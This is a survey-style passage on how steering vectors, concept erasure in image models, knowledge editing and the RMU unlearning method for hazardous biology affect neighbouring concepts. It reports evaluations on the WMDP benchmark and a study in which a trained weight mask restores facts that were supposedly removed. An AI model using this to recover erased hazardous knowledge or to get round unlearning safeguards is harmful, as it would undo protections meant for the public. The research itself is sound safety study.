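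In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models toward 150 concepts, 50 at each of three levels of abstraction. Difference-of-means steering succeeded in 9% to 12% of attempts for surface features such as emojis or bold text, 21% to 30% for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question, and 20% to 27% for personas and topics. The rates are low because they include attempts at every strength, many of them too weak or too strong. Success didn't rise steadily with abstraction, since the most abstract concepts weren't the easiest to steer toward.

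Steering sometimes works well on surface features. In Bas and Novak's experiments, style and format cues reached some of the highest scores at their best steering strength, though double spacing worked much better than capital letters. Public figures such as Marie Curie and Albert Einstein were the hardest to steer toward, averaging 51.4, compared with 89.1 when a prompt asked the same model to imitate them. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a model's general disposition but can't supply detailed knowledge about a person.

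Narrowness may still overlap with closeness in some of these cases. A vector for Marie Curie could produce a generic physicist, and one for "hooray" could produce "hurrah". The judges scored only the requested target, so a near miss would look the same as no effect. Narrow concepts may also be harder because their directions rotate more. Robertson and colleagues noticed that their most specific concepts tended to have the highest ratios, though one quite specific concept, an interest in cryptography, had one of the lowest.

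### Which results contradict the claim?

Of these results, only those on expert paths directly contradict the prediction that more overlap means more spillover. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that more overlap did mean more spillover, and they tested many more concepts, some of them much closer together, using the kind of steering vectors the prediction is about. Their evidence is stronger, so the prediction still stands for moderately related concepts, at least for answers that depend on a single word.

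The evidence is stronger against the broader claim that closeness is the main reason steering fails to reach its target. London and Paris are close, yet steering from one to the other worked at the right layer. Many behaviours steer badly for reasons unrelated to how close they are to other concepts, such as inconsistent examples or poor alignment with the output. A developer who wants to know whether a vector will work should check for these problems first.

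But these measures don't predict what else the vector will change. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measured side effects, but only on 50 unrelated prompts, which wouldn't show damage to a neighbouring concept. A concept with consistent examples and high linear accuracy could be easy to steer, yet steering it could also change a close neighbour. To isolate the effect of closeness, researchers would need to choose targets that are equally consistent and equally well aligned with the output but differ in how close their nearest neighbour is. They would then need to measure the change in both the target and the neighbour.

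## What happens to neighbouring concepts when an image model is made to forget one?

Removing a concept from an image model tests the effect of closeness more directly than steering does, because researchers usually measure both how thoroughly they removed the concept and what happened to its neighbours. The results are also easy to see. If a developer makes a model forget cats, its pictures of tigers show whether the edit also damaged its ability to draw them.

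Nearly all of this research uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model first released in 2022. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers use those vectors to guide each step.

### Redirecting a prompt

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe the principle behind most methods, which is to redirect the concept's prompt to a substitute. Let ε(p) be the noise that the original model predicts for a prompt p, and ε′(p) the edited model's prediction. To erase a concept c using a substitute s, training minimises

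‖ε′(c) − ε(s)‖² + ‖ε′(n) − ε(n)‖²

The first term makes the edited model respond to "cat" as the original responded to the substitute prompt, which is often empty. The second term keeps the response to a neutral prompt n unchanged. Neither term preserves the response to "tiger" unless the developer adds that prompt.

Researchers measure the damage by generating pictures from a prompt such as "a tiger" and running an image classifier on them. They then compare the share of pictures in which the classifier detects a tiger before and after the erasure. A long answer from a language model can't be checked as easily.

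### Forgetting cats

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench from more than 100 concepts. Each concept to be erased comes with similar concepts that should survive, and usually with paraphrases that should disappear too. For "cat", the paraphrases include "kitten" and "tabby", and the similar concepts include "tiger" and "lynx". The researchers applied five erasure methods and generated ten pictures for each of more than ten prompts per concept. Their classifier was CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. After each method had erased "cat", CLIP recognised the requested concept in this percentage of pictures:

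| Method | Cat | Paraphrases (average of three) | Lynx | Tiger | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100 | 96 | 94 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Receler | 5 | 7 | 12 | 27 | 15 | 100 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 69 | 86 | 45 | 100 |
| ESD | 14 | 38 | 75 | 94 | 42 | 100 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 48 | 74 | 99 | 77 | 100 |
| UCE | 47 | 64 | 69 | 90 | 68 | 100 |

Receler adds small "eraser" layers to the model and trains them against prompts designed to bring the concept back. It removed cats most thoroughly, even when prompts paraphrased the word, but it also removed most of the tigers. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, which takes a few seconds. It kept most of the tigers but also nearly half of the cats.

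These two methods suggest a trade-off between erasing the target and sparing its neighbours, but the other three show that it isn't strict. MACE removed cats almost as well as Receler and kept 86% of the tigers. AdvUnlearn did better than UCE at both removing cats and sparing the three similar animals.

The averages over ten erased animals show a similar pattern. UCE left the target in 42% of pictures and barely harmed similar animals, whose rate fell from 85% to 83%. The other four methods left the target in 8% to 25% of pictures, and the rate for similar animals fell to between 64% and 66%. ESD left the target in three times as many pictures as Receler and harmed similar animals at least as much. So stronger erasure often does more harm to similar animals, but a method can also harm them without erasing much of the target.

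Erasing one concept damaged similar concepts more for artists' styles than for animals. After Amara and colleagues erased one painter's style, such as Van Gogh's, accuracy on similar painters, such as Cézanne, fell from 69% to 61% with the erasure method UCE and to 23% with another, Receler.

The classifier still recognised 100% of houses and hot-air balloons with every method, which suggests that the damage depends on how close a concept is to the erased one. But these are only two objects, both easy to recognise, so moderate damage to them wouldn't show up. A picture can also get worse and remain recognisable. After UCE erased "cat", pictures of the concepts that should have survived fell from 88 to 72 for freedom from visual flaws, as scored by a model trained on human ratings. MACE and AdvUnlearn caused about the same loss of quality, so UCE spared the neighbours less than the classifier's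 count suggests.

The classifier, CLIP, is also less reliable for close concepts. It recognised a seal in only 53% of the original model's pictures of seals, and in 68% after ESD had been used to erase seals. CLIP probably confuses seals with similar animals, so a small change in the pictures can raise or lower that percentage.

Amara and colleagues also tried to fix this by adding tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to preserve. This partly restored both, although visual flaws remained. But as the researchers added more of these neighbours, the model regained more of its ability to draw cats. They show this with sample pictures rather than counts, so the size of the effect is unclear.

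### Missing variants and damaging neighbours

An erasure can also remove too much and too little at once. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) combined 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "small red wooden car". Erasing "car" should stop the model from drawing a car for any of the 64 car prompts and leave its other images unchanged. They tested six methods, four of them also in EraseBench, and measured each prompt's distance from the target both by the similarity between the CLIP text embeddings of the prompt and the target and by the number of attributes that differed.

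The methods removed the target and its closest variants, but more distant variants remained more often. For example, models made to forget "bird" still drew a red bird. The methods also damaged objects they should have kept, especially those closest to the target. Models made to forget "blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair. When the target was "cup", four of the methods cut the share of pictures showing a cup from 92% to 10% or less, but they also cut the share showing a wine glass from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

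Both failures make sense if the effect of an edit fades with distance from the erased prompt, because that distance doesn't follow category boundaries. A small red wooden cup is a cup, but its prompt may be as far from "cup" as "wine glass" is. An edit broad enough to remove the wooden cup would then damage the wine glass too.

The problem is worse for broad categories. After one method erased "vehicle", prompts for specific vehicles such as cars and buses still produced a vehicle more than 90% of the time. Erasing an object's variants one after another removed the object more completely than erasing them all at once, though that comparison measured only the effect on that object, not on neighbouring concepts.

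Saha and colleagues also found spillover that doesn't depend on how closely related the concepts are. After they erased "bench" and asked for a wooden bench and a bird, the model drew a wooden bird. In prompts like this, the attribute meant for the erased object appeared on the other object in 35% of pictures before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards.

Their averages suggest that the damage spreads further than EraseBench indicates. Accuracy on the objects that should have survived fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. Most of these objects are far from the target (the list for "cup" includes zebras and traffic lights), so damage to close neighbours can't explain the whole drop. The prompts may also contribute, since a model may lose the ability to draw an unusual combination, such as a rubber zebra, more easily than the ability to draw a plain house.

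### Choosing the substitute

The concept that replaces the forgotten one affects how far the damage spreads. Bui and colleagues reasoned that turning an English springer, a breed of spaniel, into another dog should change the model's weights less than turning it into nothing in particular. The same idea applies to steering between two close concepts, where a short push leaves what they share in place.

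They tested it on 25 objects in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, with 500 pictures of each object. A picture counted as correct if the object was among an image classifier's five best guesses. When they used an empty prompt as the substitute, erasing one object mostly damaged others in its group. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which were drawn worse whichever object they erased. The original model already drew these two poorly, so a concept can be fragile without being close to the target. As with personality traits, erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first, so distance alone can't explain the damage.

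The experiment's design probably makes closeness seem a little more important than it is. Bui and colleagues chose each object's neighbours from the labels the classifier gave to pictures of that object. For example, "Clumber spaniel" was among the ten best guesses for 315 of the 500 pictures of English springers. The classifier confuses these neighbours most easily, so a slight loss of detail could lower their scores while a church remained easy to recognise. Counting a picture as correct when the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses reduces this problem.

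They then erased one object from each group using seven different substitutes:

- A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the target least.
- Unrelated objects did about as much damage as an empty prompt.
- A broader category, such as "dog" for the springer, still harmed related concepts and erased the target slightly less well.
- A close relative that wasn't a synonym, such as a Clumber spaniel for the springer or a moving van for a garbage truck, preserved other concepts best while still erasing the target.

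Their method, AGE, searches for such a substitute automatically during training. In one test, they erased five of ten objects at once and checked the other five. Accuracy on those other five was 97.6% in the original model, 95.6% after AGE and 49.5% after UCE, although UCE erased the targets slightly more completely. The ten objects included a church, a golf ball and a fish, so UCE badly damaged concepts that weren't close to its targets. The finding that damage stays local may therefore hold only when a developer erases one concept at a time.

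In the 2026 revision of *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared five kinds of substitute for ten targets, using the same erasure method throughout. They measured how far each concept's score fell relative to its score in the original model. The last column below is the neighbours' loss divided by the target's loss.

| Substitute (example for "cat") | Target's loss | Neighbours' loss | Random concepts' loss | Neighbours' loss / target's loss |
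|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target (kitten) | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.33 |
| Looks similar (tiger) | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.20 |
| General or empty (animal) | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| Sibling that excludes the target (wolf) | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.15 |
| Unrelated (chair) | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 0.18 |

With every kind of substitute, neighbours lost six to ten times as much as random concepts. This consistency is good evidence that closeness matters.

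Replacing the target with a sibling that can't also be the target, as a wolf can't be a cat, did the least damage to neighbouring concepts for the amount of erasure achieved. But the advantage over unrelated objects was modest, and replacing the target with an unrelated object erased much more of it. A developer might get a similar result by using an unrelated substitute with a weaker edit.

The full SELECT method uses a language model to propose siblings of the target concept, then discards those that too readily evoke things associated with the target. It redirects the target to the sibling that fits most naturally into the same sentences, and adds other siblings to the list of concepts to preserve. For "cat", the substitute was "dog", and the protected concepts were raccoons, lions, tigers, bears and wolves.

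Zhang and colleagues added SELECT to an existing erasure method, SPEED, and tested it on nine targets. On average, the target remained in 0.5% of pictures, compared with 46% when SPEED used an empty prompt. Accuracy on neighbouring concepts was 92.5%, compared with 91.4%, so SELECT erased far more without additional harm to them. But Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they had protected the neighbours they tested. If they had, accuracy might have been lower for an unprotected neighbour, such as a lynx.

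Their experiment with celebrities suggests that protecting siblings matters. They erased 100 people at once and couldn't protect each one's siblings, because some of those siblings were also due for erasure. Redirecting each person to another celebrity still erased the targets more effectively than redirecting everyone to "a person", but it did slightly more damage to the 100 celebrities meant to be kept. Accuracy on those celebrities fell from 89.3% to 88.7% with SPEED and from 79.0% to 76.9% with MACE. A good substitute doesn't seem to be enough when the targets and the concepts to preserve are close together.

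### Removing only what is distinctive

Another approach from 2026 is to identify what a target shares with its neighbours and leave it in place. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, do this without retraining the model. An earlier method, AdaVD, subtracts the part of each cross-attention vector that lies along the target's vector t. Their method, CARE, subtracts the part along a different direction:

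d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

The M rows of B are the vectors of the concepts to preserve, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse shrinks the part of t that those concepts share. As with LEACE, the direction depends on a covariance matrix, but this one describes the concepts to preserve rather than activations in general. CARE protects the neighbours more when γ is small, and does the same as AdaVD when γ is very large.

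Protecting a neighbour in this way also preserves the part of the target that the two share. Suppose one neighbour a and one target b both have length 1, with cosine similarity r. As γ approaches zero, d points along b − ra, which is perpendicular to a. Removing it leaves a untouched and turns b into ra. At r = 0.9, the target keeps 90% of its length, all of it in the neighbour's direction. This may be enough if the aim is to turn Snoopy into a generic cartoon character, but not if the shared part is itself unwanted.

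When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, CARE removed him slightly better than AdaVD and changed pictures of Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob less. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey became harder to remove, especially with CARE. The score for how well the pictures matched his name fell from 26.6 to 19.9 with AdaVD, but only to 22.6 with CARE.

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested much closer neighbours by erasing a single breed of dog. Their method automatically finds related concepts and reinforces them as it suppresses the target. Accuracy on other breeds fell from 100% to between 42% and 74% with nine earlier methods, and to between 76% and 79% with theirs. When the target was a Chesapeake Bay retriever, GLoCE preserved other breeds best among the earlier methods, at 74%, but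 it left the retriever in 84% of pictures. Even the best result lost about a fifth of the pictures of other breeds, so very close neighbours remain hard to preserve.

Concepts can also look alike without being related in meaning. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that methods that use reference pictures to learn what to erase may also suppress unrelated objects with a similar shape or pose. A developer who protects only concepts with related meanings would miss these objects.

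### From pictures to text

Language models may behave differently. People usually ask an image model for a concept by name, and many of these methods change how the model responds to that name. But people can ask a language model about hazardous virology without naming it, and the model can reveal what it knows over many sentences. The survival of red birds and wooden cups suggests that unusual questions could get around an erasure in a language model too, but counts of generated images don't show how often that would happen.

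Stable Diffusion is small and old by current standards, and a larger model might separate close concepts better. Researchers also run most tests straight after the edit. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) points out that they have given little attention to whether an erasure survives later fine-tuning.

The choice of substitute is the hardest part to transfer to language models. Drawing a dog in place of a cat is harmless, and anyone can see that it isn't a cat. If a developer redirected questions about one dangerous virus to a closely related virus, the model might give equally dangerous advice, or false information that a reader couldn't recognise as false. Developers can also redirect a language model's internal representations rather than its answers, but they still have to choose a substitute for the dangerous ones.

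## Why does editing one fact change related facts?

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known method of knowledge editing called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). A short formula predicts how much changing one fact with ROME will disturb others.

### A layer as a store of facts

Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. To find where a model stores facts, Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject of prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored the original activations one location at a time. Among the early steps in the model's computation, the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name did most to recover the correct answer.

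They therefore treat such an MLP as a store of keys and values. Its first half turns the activation at the end of the name into a vector k, the key, which identifies the subject. Its second half is a matrix W, and the product Wk is the value, which carries what the model knows about the subject. To move the Eiffel Tower to New York, ROME works in three steps:

1. Average the key for "Eiffel Tower" over 50 short random openings that end with the name. Call the result k\*.
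2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "New York", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a".
3. Change W so that k\* now gives v\*.

Many changes to W would achieve the third step. ROME uses the one that least disturbs the outputs for keys found in ordinary text:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is a covariance matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that describes how large the keys typically are in each direction. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, work out what this does to any other key, kⱼ. Multiplying both sides by kⱼ gives

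Ŵkⱼ − Wkⱼ = (v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the change to the Eiffel Tower's value. The fraction is the share of that change reaching the other subject. It is large when the two keys are similar, but the inverse covariance gives little weight to similarity in directions where most keys are large. LEACE weights directions in much the same way when it erases a concept.

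Suppose each key contains only two numbers, where the first is about 10 for every subject and the second varies from subject to subject. C then has roughly 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the Eiffel Tower, with the key (10, 2), the denominator is 100/100 + 4/1 = 5.

| Subject | Key | Share of the change, ignoring C | Share of the change in ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower (edited) | (10, 2) | 100% | 100% |
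| The Louvre (near) | (10, 1.5) | 99% | 80% |
| A lake in Peru (far) | (10, −0.5) | 95% | 0% |

The covariance keeps the edit from pushing nearly everything toward New York. The model places the lake where it did before, but the Louvre still gets four fifths of the push. Whether the model then places the Louvre in New York depends on how strongly it associated the Louvre with Paris before the edit.

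The share also depends on which of the two subjects the developer edits. If the developer edited the Louvre instead, the denominator would be 3.25, and 123% of the change would reach the Eiffel Tower. In this example, editing the subject with the less distinctive key affects the other subject more. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

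To measure such damage, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert. Each comes with questions about nearby subjects that share the original answer, such as other sights in Paris. The neighbourhood score is the share of these questions on which the edited model still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the inserted false one.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME lowered this score from 83.0% to 78.9%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact lowered it to 10.3%. So the weighting in ROME's formula and the restriction to one layer seem to protect neighbours fairly well after a single edit.

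An older test, zsRE, measures accuracy on unrelated facts instead. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-2 XL, accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%, while the neighbourhood score on CounterFact fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. This supports the idea that editing mainly damages close neighbours, though the tests use different scoring rules, and accuracy that starts at 24% has less room to fall.

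### When the edited subject is in the prompt

CounterFact's questions about the Louvre don't mention the edited subject, the Eiffel Tower. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, tested prompts that do contain the edited subject. They made 1,683 edits to GPT-J, one at a time, and measured how often the model ranked the correct answer above the edited one.

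| Prompt, after moving the Eiffel Tower to New York | Before the edit | After ROME |
|---|---|---|
| The Louvre's location | 82.4% | 79.5% |
| The Louvre's location, after a sentence stating the edit | 62.0% | 30.4% |
| The Eiffel Tower's colour | 79.7% | 11.9% |

On questions about the subject's other properties, such as its colour, the edited GPT-J gave the edited answer an average probability of 48.4% and the correct answer 3.3%. When a sentence stating the edit came before a question about a neighbour, the averages were 24.9% and 10.5%. The unedited model also gave the correct answers low probabilities, 8.8% and 13.8% on the two kinds of question, and the extra sentence misled it somewhat, but neither fact explains why an edited model would give New York as the Eiffel Tower's colour.

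Related facts change partly because a key mostly identifies the subject rather than the attribute being asked about. Questions about the Eiffel Tower's colour and location therefore use nearly the same key, and the share in the formula is close to 100%. The edited model keeps the colour only if the new value v\* still encodes it. ROME's penalty protects only the model's predictions for what follows "Eiffel Tower is a".

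Wang and colleagues found that attention makes this worse. When the model is about to answer, attention heads in the later layers gather information from earlier tokens. After an edit, some of these heads give too much weight to the edited subject and too little to the rest of the prompt.

They tested this explanation in three ways. First, they ran the edited model, copied the outputs of six consecutive layers into the original model and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Copying MLP outputs from around the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.6 percentage points. Copying attention outputs from higher layers lowered it by up to 3.7 points, although the edit hadn't changed any attention weights. The whole edit lowered it by 5.3 points.

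They then compared attention before and after each edit. The more attention shifted, the more probable the edited answer was, with a correlation of 0.49 for neighbours and 0.62 for the subject's other properties. The most informative measure was the largest increase in any single head's attention to the last token of the subject's name.

Finally, they restored the original model's attention pattern in ten layers of the edited model. This cut the probability of the edited answer by 54% in one task and 90% in the other. Of the three tests, this is the best evidence that attention causes the errors, because it changes attention while leaving the edit in place.

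These failures have little to do with whether two properties are close in meaning. Colour and location differ in meaning, but they share a key because they belong to the same subject.

### Which neighbours should change?

Editing one fact should change some related facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The First Lady should then change from Jill Biden to Melania Trump, while the capital, currency and language should stay the same.

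An edit that makes Trump the president should also change the First Lady but not the currency. Both are properties of the United States, so questions about them look up nearly the same key, and an editor can't use closeness to separate the fact that should change from the one that shouldn't. Even when spillover reaches the right fact, it doesn't produce the right answer, because the formula gives every neighbour a scaled copy of the same change, which was designed to produce "Trump" and not "Melania Trump".

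The rule that the First Lady is the president's spouse links the two facts. Huang and colleagues took such rules from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used them to list what should change with each edit. They also listed facts that share the subject but don't depend on the edited relation. They made single edits to GPT-J with five editing methods and checked both lists. On average, the methods updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and wrongly changed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same.

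Huang and colleagues also sorted the edits into thirds by how similar the neighbours' keys were to the edited key. Greater similarity was associated with more damage to facts that should have stayed the same. For facts that should have changed, moderate similarity was associated with more successful updates, but high similarity could be associated with fewer when the neighbours needed different answers. These are only correlations, because they didn't vary the similarity themselves, but they suggest that making keys less similar would protect some facts and prevent useful updates to others.

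An editing method can also fail by changing too little. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 311,000 test cases built from Wikidata, covering 25 fields. Some questions depend on the edited fact, often through several steps or under another name. Others share at most part of it, and their answers should stay the same. ROME and AlphaEdit, a later method, preserved 95% to 99% of those answers but got only 36% to 55% of the dependent questions right. In Llama 3.1 8B, ROME scored 51.4% on the dependent questions, no better than the unedited model's 51.8%, partly because about a quarter of its edits failed.

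The 95% seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that editors changed most of the facts they should have left alone. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. Huang and colleagues asked about the edited subject, while many of the questions in *UNIEDIT* share only a relation or an answer with the edit, or nothing at all. Chen and colleagues also found that answers were harder to preserve when a question shared both the relation and the answer with the edit than when it shared only the answer.

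### Does overlap in storage explain the damage?

The formula gives the edited matrix's output exactly, so overlap between keys must cause some interference in that output. How much this interference affects the model's answers has to be measured.

Hu and colleagues computed the share for every pair of 128 subjects in 11 models. It was close to zero for most pairs, but every layer of every model had some pairs with substantial overlap. They attribute the overlap to superposition. Within a model family, larger models had less overlap, so edits to them should interfere less.

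In the first layer of GPT-J, the share reached 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues infer that editing that layer to make French one man's native language would also make it the other's. They consider the two men closely related because both are native speakers of Russian. But the share was also 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which come from different companies.

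Spelling is a more likely explanation. The key comes from the last token of the name, and GPT-J's first MLP runs in parallel with attention, so its input contains no information from earlier tokens. Two names that end in the same token therefore have identical keys in that layer, whatever they refer to. ROME edits later layers, where attention has already added information from the rest of the name, so these two pairs may be easier to separate in practice. Still, they show that facts can be close in the weights for reasons unrelated to meaning.

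Two facts can also share a subject and a relation. For example, the Roman Empire lay in both Europe and Asia. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SetKE*, point out that changing "Europe" to "Africa" may turn both answers into "Africa". They compared 500 facts that overlap in this way with 500 ordinary ones, and three editing methods, including ROME, generally did worse on the overlapping facts. We'd expect this if one key can retrieve only one value.

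### Keeping the edit away from other facts

If overlapping keys cause the damage, an editor could restrict its changes to directions that other keys don't use. *AlphaEdit* (2024) does this. It collects the keys of a large sample of facts to preserve, as the columns of a matrix K₀, and finds the directions in which these keys have practically no extent, which are called their null space. It then builds a matrix P that keeps only those directions, so that PK₀ = 0, and allows only changes to W of the form ΔP. For every preserved key,

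(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the output stays the same however large the edit is.

This can't protect a fact that uses the same key as the edited one, because any change to the output for that key affects both. When the keys are merely similar, it can protect the other fact but weakens the edit. Huang and colleagues prove that if an edit must leave a neighbour's output exactly unchanged, the largest change that an update of a given size can make to the target is multiplied by √(1 − d²), where d is the cosine similarity between the two keys. At d = 0.99, 14% is left. Perpendicular removal of a close concept leaves the same fraction of its neighbour.

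Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and added newer models. After 2,000 edits, at least 99% of the CounterFact edits and 93% of the zsRE edits had succeeded in each of the four models below. The neighbour columns come from CounterFact and the unrelated ones from zsRE.

| Model | Neighbours, before | Neighbours, after | Unrelated facts, before | Unrelated facts, after |
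|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5% | 69.0% | 31.9% | 32.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1% | 66.1% | 25.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-J | 83.4% | 75.7% | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.0% | 80.0% | 37.2% | 46.3% |

Neighbours lost between 4 and 21 points, while unrelated facts lost none. The two tests have different scoring rules, but the pattern is the same in all four models. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and a neighbour's key may lie partly outside the directions those keys span.

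The projection does help. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3 8B, also with 2,000 requests, the neighbourhood score was 65.6% with AlphaEdit and 47.4% with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that makes many edits at once. But when they tested facts about the edited subject itself, AlphaEdit wrongly changed 71.2% of those that should have stayed the same, the most of the five editors. The projection can't protect these facts because they share a key with the edit.

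AlphaEdit also has limits unrelated to closeness. After 5,000 edits, the four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested at that scale preferred the new fact only about half the time, no better than chance. GPT-J was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, which nobody has explained, so the drop may partly come from a fault in the evaluation. In Phi-3 and Gemma 2, AlphaEdit failed to insert most facts, possibly because their layers are built differently. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models wrote incoherent text, but they couldn't establish whether the editing or the published code caused this.

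### Old facts that survive the edit

An edit that succeeds on every test may still leave the old fact in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for the old facts in models edited with ROME and MEMIT. They trained a single mask, which sets some of the weights in an edited layer to zero, to make the model prefer the original answers again across 3,000 different edits. They then tested the mask on edits it hadn't been trained on.

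In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a mask that set between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights to zero reversed 82% to 90% of the training edits and 68% to 82% of the new ones. Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer at most 7% of the time. A mask shared by thousands of edits can't contain the original answers for subjects that weren't in its training edits, so the edited models must still have contained them. The new edits involved the same ten relations as the training edits, and the mask might work less well on other relations.

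Holmov and colleagues then measured how much each part of the model contributed to its answer. An edit made the edited layer write an unusually strong signal, and attention in later layers surged in response, while the later MLPs behaved much as before. The mask removed this surge. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%, so ROME seems to depend on the surge. It may be a large part of how the edit works, although Wang and colleagues treated it as a harmful side effect.

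This would help explain why edits change so few of the facts that follow from them. If an edit only suppresses the old answer when its subject is mentioned, a question that doesn't mention the subject can still retrieve that answer. ROME and MEMIT are also poor tools for removing dangerous knowledge, since anyone with access to the weights could train such a mask. Holmov and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit, which changes the same kind of weights but under the extra constraint.

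## What does unlearning hazardous biology do to ordinary biology?

Knowledge editing changes one fact at a time, but a developer who wants a safer model has to remove a whole body of knowledge, usually without a list of the facts in it. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced the standard test for this, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions, 1,273 of which are on biology.

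The WMDP benchmark divides biology into three levels: general biology, which a model should keep; specialist topics, such as expert virology and methods for reconstructing viruses; and instructions for weapons. It tests only the second level, which contains precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous knowledge, because publishing questions about the third would itself help attackers. The approach therefore depends on spillover. A developer removes the second level and hopes that the damage reaches the third but not general biology.

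Unlearning also reduced the model's knowledge of more sensitive biology. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish as it did on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. But the damage extended to introductory virology as well.

### How RMU works

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the method that came with the benchmark, trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes hazardous text:

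1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model and choose one of the earlier layers.
2. Draw a random vector u of length 1 and keep it fixed throughout training.
3. Run the model on the forget set. For each token, penalise the squared distance between the activation at the chosen layer and c·u, where the number c sets how long the activation should become.
4. Run both the model and the frozen copy on the retain set, and penalise the squared distance between their activations.
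5. Add the two penalties and adjust the weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

If M(t) is the model's activation for token t and M₀(t) is the frozen copy's, training minimises

average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the retain set

where α sets how much weight the retain set gets. After training, hazardous text produces long activations in a meaningless direction, which the later layers can't process.

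The three trained layers only have to distinguish text like the forget set from text like the retain set and scramble the former, because nothing in this formula refers to a fact or a concept. A passage about how a vaccine works is much more like a virology paper from the forget set than a Wikipedia article about a football club from the retain set, so we should expect RMU to scramble the passage too.

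Average scores hide this problem:

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after RMU | MMLU, before and after RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Virology is one of 57 subjects in MMLU, so even a fall of 26.5 points in virology lowers the average across subjects by less than half a point. RMU had a similar effect in computing, where it sharply lowered accuracy on computer security but not on college computer science. It was still far more precise than three older methods, which lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 7 to 17 points and left accuracy on WMDP biology between 44% and 60%.

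### Measuring damage by distance

College biology and introductory virology give only two points on what is presumably a curve. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, set out to measure the rest of it. They had Claude Sonnet 4 name the main topic of each WMDP biology question, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar text embeddings. Claude then extracted the main facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. This produced 352,961 different questions, ordered by their distance from a WMDP topic. For influenza B virus, the order looks like this:

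| Rank of the article | Examples |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10 to 50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50 to 100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100 to 250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250 to 500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | European Sky Shield Initiative, lists of films |

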